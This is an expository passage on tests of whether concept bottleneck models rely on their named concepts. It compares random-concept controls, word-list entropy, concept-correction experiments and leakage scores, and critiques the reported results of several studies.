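A useful test has to distinguish a model that relies on what its concepts mean from one that uses their scores as a code. Task accuracy doesn't distinguish them, and concept accuracy does so only when the concept labels describe the individual image. Other tests range from checking the word list to experimenting on the trained model.

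### Replacing the concepts with a matched random set

The easiest experiment is to train the same CBM twice, once with the chosen concepts and once with random ones. If the two models are equally accurate, the accuracy is no evidence for the chosen concepts.

The relevant and random lists need the same number of concepts, because longer lists preserve more of the backbone's features. Tapli and colleagues' relevant list was nearly twice as long as their random one. Debole and colleagues restricted three kinds of CBM to the 112 standard bird attributes, and the models classified birds less accurately than in their original papers, where the lists had up to ten thousand concepts. The researchers suspect that longer lists retain more information about the label even if the concepts are meaningless. Filters can remove different numbers of words from each list, so the sizes should match after filtering.

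The two heads should also be equally sparse, because sparsity tends to hurt random concepts more than relevant ones. The penalty on the weights has to be adjusted until both heads have the same NEC, because using the same penalty for both can leave one head with more non-zero weights than the other.

A less obvious difference is the angle between concept vectors. If the text vectors for random strings are closer to parallel than those for real phrases, the random list will do worse for purely geometric reasons. One way to avoid this is to take the real concepts' vectors and turn them all by the same random rotation Q. Since

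(W_c Q)(W_c Q)ᵀ = W_c W_cᵀ,

the rotated vectors have the same lengths and angles as before, but their directions no longer correspond to the words. Repeating this with several rotations would show how much the accuracy varies by chance.

If the chosen concepts outperform random ones in this comparison, they carry more usable information about the label. Their scores may still have the wrong names, since swapping two names changes no predictions. A list that contains "cars" and "a car" would also do well at recognising cars. Failing to outperform random concepts doesn't prove much either. On the artificial coloured shapes, trained heads were almost perfect with both faithful and unfaithful concept layers, so even a perfect concept layer could not have beaten a random one by much.

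A random-concept control would be just as useful for text. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a CBM with 195 concepts to sort illustrated news articles into four categories. It was 98.1% accurate, against 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. With joint training, three suitable concept scores can be enough for a linear classifier to separate four classes, so random concepts might have done as well. They also tested CBMs on two text-only datasets, but did not include a random concept set in either experiment.

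### Scoring the word list before training

Tapli and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a trained CBM. A vision-language model scores an image against every concept. They standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest, and turn these into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(c_k) / Σ_j exp(c_j).

They then calculate the entropy of the shares,

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

and average it over the images. If all 100 concepts have equal shares, H is ln 100, or about 4.61. If one concept has nearly everything, H is close to zero. The team prefers low values, on the assumption that a good explanation uses few concepts.

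| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

Thirty-nine concepts with equal shares would have an entropy of 3.66, and about 96 would have an entropy of 4.57. The entropy gap between relevant and random concepts is narrower for the birds, at 0.25 instead of 0.9.

Part of that 0.25 may come from the difference in list length. The bird list had 370 concepts, so its top 100 were more than a quarter of it, and their scores probably varied more than those of the top 100 of 2,500 strings. If all the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.42 for the shorter list and 4.51 for the longer one. So using only the top 100 doesn't make lists of different lengths fully comparable.

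The results also depend heavily on the vision-language model, which is SAIL in the table. With CLIP, which label-free CBMs normally use, the ImageNet100 values were 4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman law. For the birds, Roman law (4.422) did better than the bird attributes (4.456). These results are hard to reconcile with the team's claim that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts for every model they tried.

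They also used entropy to clean up a list in which a quarter of the entries were random words. They report that random words made up 17.9% of the entries removed this way, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. These figures are puzzling, because about 25% of the entries removed at random should be random words.

Even a reliable entropy score would measure only the word list. The score is fixed before the concept layer or head is trained, so a linear CBM that undoes its bottleneck gets the same score as one that relies on its concepts.

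### Correcting the concepts

When a person edits a concept score and the prediction changes, it can look as though the model uses the concept. In a linear head, however, a class score is a weighted sum of concept scores. Raising the score c_j by Δ changes the class score by

w_j × Δ,

where w_j is the concept's weight for that class. This is true for every concept with a non-zero weight, including "yeoxs". The edit reveals nothing that one couldn't read from the weight. The informative question is whether correct values make the predictions more accurate.

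In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to check this, using pictures of two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines a robot's type from body parts such as a round head or pointy feet, so the correct value of each concept is known.

A CBM trained on the rule's own concepts classified 84.5% of the robots correctly. Correcting the concepts of every robot whose prediction seemed likely to change raised its accuracy to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary network. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM, which learned its concepts from CLIP's labels, from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than chance.

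They found a similar contrast on photographs of 25 bird species, though in a single run. Corrections raised the accuracy of a CBM with human concept labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. Anyone choosing between the two by task accuracy before corrections would have picked the label-free CBM, even though corrections made it worse.

An edit can lower accuracy either by supplying a new value or by erasing the old score. To separate these causes, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the robot experiment using the model's own answers as the edits. If the model gave "pointy feet" a probability of 0.7, they entered "yes". The table shows the change in accuracy on the edited robots, averaged over different numbers of edits. It also includes a CEM.

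| Model | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, concepts from the rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| CEM, concepts from the rule | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Label-free CBM, labels from CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |

For the label-free CBM, an edit moves a concept score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. These edits lowered accuracy by 11 points even when they kept the model's own concept answers, so the head had been using the exact scores. Editing to the true concept values didn't help at all. The CEM also lost accuracy when given its own answers, but true values more than made up for the loss, so it used both the concept values and other information.

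The team attributes the drop in accuracy when the model's own concept predictions are converted to yes or no to leakage, but some of the drop may come from losing legitimate information. A probability of 0.5 for a barely visible body part gives the head information about the model's uncertainty, which a plain yes or no removes. The converted values may also be more extreme than any the head received in training. Repeating the comparison on images where the concepts are plainly visible would reduce the loss of information about uncertainty.

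The size of the gain from correcting concepts is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on them. A model that already detects every concept correctly would gain nothing, even if it relied on them heavily. The pictures were so small that the CBM could only guess whether a robot had knees. When the researchers set the head's weight for knees to zero, accuracy before corrections rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

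The test's result also depends on who supplies the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain, and the language model's only 11%. The test should therefore use true values where available.

Some models can become more accurate when their concepts are corrected, even if they didn't use those concepts for their original predictions. The benchmark includes an energy-based CBM that predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image and switches to the concepts only after someone edits one. With the rule's concepts, its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.0% after full correction. This shows that the concept-based path works, even though the unedited predictions didn't use it.

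A CEM can also gain from corrections because its training includes some interventions, which select the vector for the true concept value. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out that the model can therefore learn to put more information about the label into this vector than into the one for the wrong value. A correction then helps partly by switching to the more informative vector. They found this effect on the bird photographs and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

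Correcting all the concepts in a CBM without a side channel also removes the concept layer from the calculation. The head receives only true values, so the result depends on what the head has learned and not on how the model predicts concepts from the image. The result also depends on where the corrected values come from. Moreau and colleagues report that their model was the only one of four to improve consistently with "expert" corrections, but the values came from the similarity scores of two pretrained models, not from people who had checked the articles.

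### Measuring leakage

Leakage scores look for undeclared information in the concept scores without changing them. Parisini and colleagues propose two. With S_i for the score and C_i for the true value of concept i, as before, the concept-task score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(S_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)] / H(Y)).

It measures how much more a concept's score reveals about the label than its true value does, as a fraction of the total uncertainty about the label. The inter-concept score does the same for pairs of concepts:

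ICL_ij = max(0, I(S_i; S_j) / √(H(S_i)H(S_j)) − I(C_i; C_j) / √(H(C_i)H(C_j))).

Both are then averaged over the concepts or pairs.

These leakage scores can reveal differences between models with the same accuracy. On one artificial dataset, two CBMs predicted every label and every concept correctly. Replacing all the concept scores with true values had no effect on one model but reduced the other's accuracy by 67 points. The model whose accuracy fell had much higher leakage scores.

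To see how general this is, Parisini and colleagues trained many CBMs in eight dataset settings. For each CBM, they measured how much less accurate it was with fully corrected concepts than a head trained on the true values. The correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concept-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the inter-concept score. The concept-task score accounts for about 25% to 70% of the variation. The researchers deliberately varied how strongly training enforced the concept labels, which affects both leakage and interventions, so the correlations would probably be lower among models trained in the same way.

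Averages over single concepts can miss many small leaks. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 100 concepts whose true values are unrelated to the class. Each concept's score has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and its mean differs by 0.4 between the classes. One score predicts the class with 58% accuracy and has a concept-task score of only 0.03. If the scores are independent within each class, the inter-concept score is almost zero, but a linear head that adds all 100 scores is right 98% of the time. Moreau and colleagues add a version of the concept-task score to their training loss and report values of 0.026 and 0.045 for their bird models, which are low but don't rule out a bypass.

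Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The difference between the two classifiers' losses estimates the task leakage, I(S; Y | C). On artificial data, the source of almost all their evidence, the estimate usually fell as they reduced the leakage. But it depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, even though true leakage can't be negative.

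Debole and colleagues also look at groups of concepts. They rank the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. They train linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two and so on, once with the true values and once with the model's scores. Their measure, LEAK, is the average amount by which the scores outperform the true values, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. It would detect the 100 small leaks in the example.

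On the bird photographs, however, LEAK was 0.01 for a label-free CBM with very inaccurate concept scores and 0.10 for an ordinary CBM with accurate ones. A likely reason is that the true bird attributes identify the species so well that a model's scores can rarely do better. A LEAK value near zero then shows only that the scores are no more useful than the true attributes for identifying the species. In their main experiments, Debole and colleagues did not compare LEAK with the effect of interventions.

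The concept-task score can also miss a wrongly named concept. If the model's score for "red wing" actually tracks beak shape, and beak shape is as informative about the species as wing colour, the two terms in the formula cancel. For CEMs, the result also depends on whether one measures the concept probabilities or the vectors that the head receives. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger training on the concept labels reduced leakage in the probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors.

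The most basic limitation of leakage scores is that they measure only what the concept scores contain, so a model that ignores its concepts can get a perfect result. In a single run on the robots, the energy-based CBM had a concept-task score of 0.0017 and an inter-concept score of 0.0000, against 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary CBM. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. When they removed the concept terms from its training loss, its accuracy rose by 8 points.

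| Test | What a good result supports | How a bypassing model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random set | The chosen concepts are more informative about the label than random ones | The scores encode the class under the wrong names |
| Entropy of the word list | The words suit the images, according to one vision-language model | The test doesn't involve the trained model |
| Own answers, then true values | The head makes correct use of concept values | The model uses the concepts only after an edit |
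| Leakage scores | The scores contain little undeclared information | Small leaks add up, or the model ignores the scores |

### The smallest set that would support the claim

To say that a model reasons through its concepts is to make three claims, and each needs its own test.

The first claim is that the image affects the prediction only through the concept scores. In a plain CBM, this follows from the architecture. If a model has another path from image to prediction, Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score measures how much the predictions depend on it. The energy-based CBM would fail this test.

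The tests should also check that each concept score depends on the visible feature it is named after. If it does, hiding the wing should change the wing scores much more than hiding the beak does. The photographs should include unusual combinations, such as a bird whose wing colour is rare for its species, so that the model can't get the concepts right just by recognising the species.

The third is that the head uses the scores as information about those things. Replacing the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers should lower accuracy only slightly where the concepts are plainly visible, and replacing them with the true values should raise accuracy where the model has misread a concept. The first replacement matters because it can expose a head that relies on small differences between scores that give the same yes-or-no answer.

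These tests need concept labels for individual images, but only for a test sample, so they are feasible for label-free CBMs too. A CBM with random strings can't pass them, because nobody knows which part of a photograph to hide for "yeoxs" or what its correct value would be. The comparison with a matched random set is not necessary, but it makes sense to run it first because it needs no concept labels. If random concepts do equally well, the model's accuracy is not evidence that its concepts matter.
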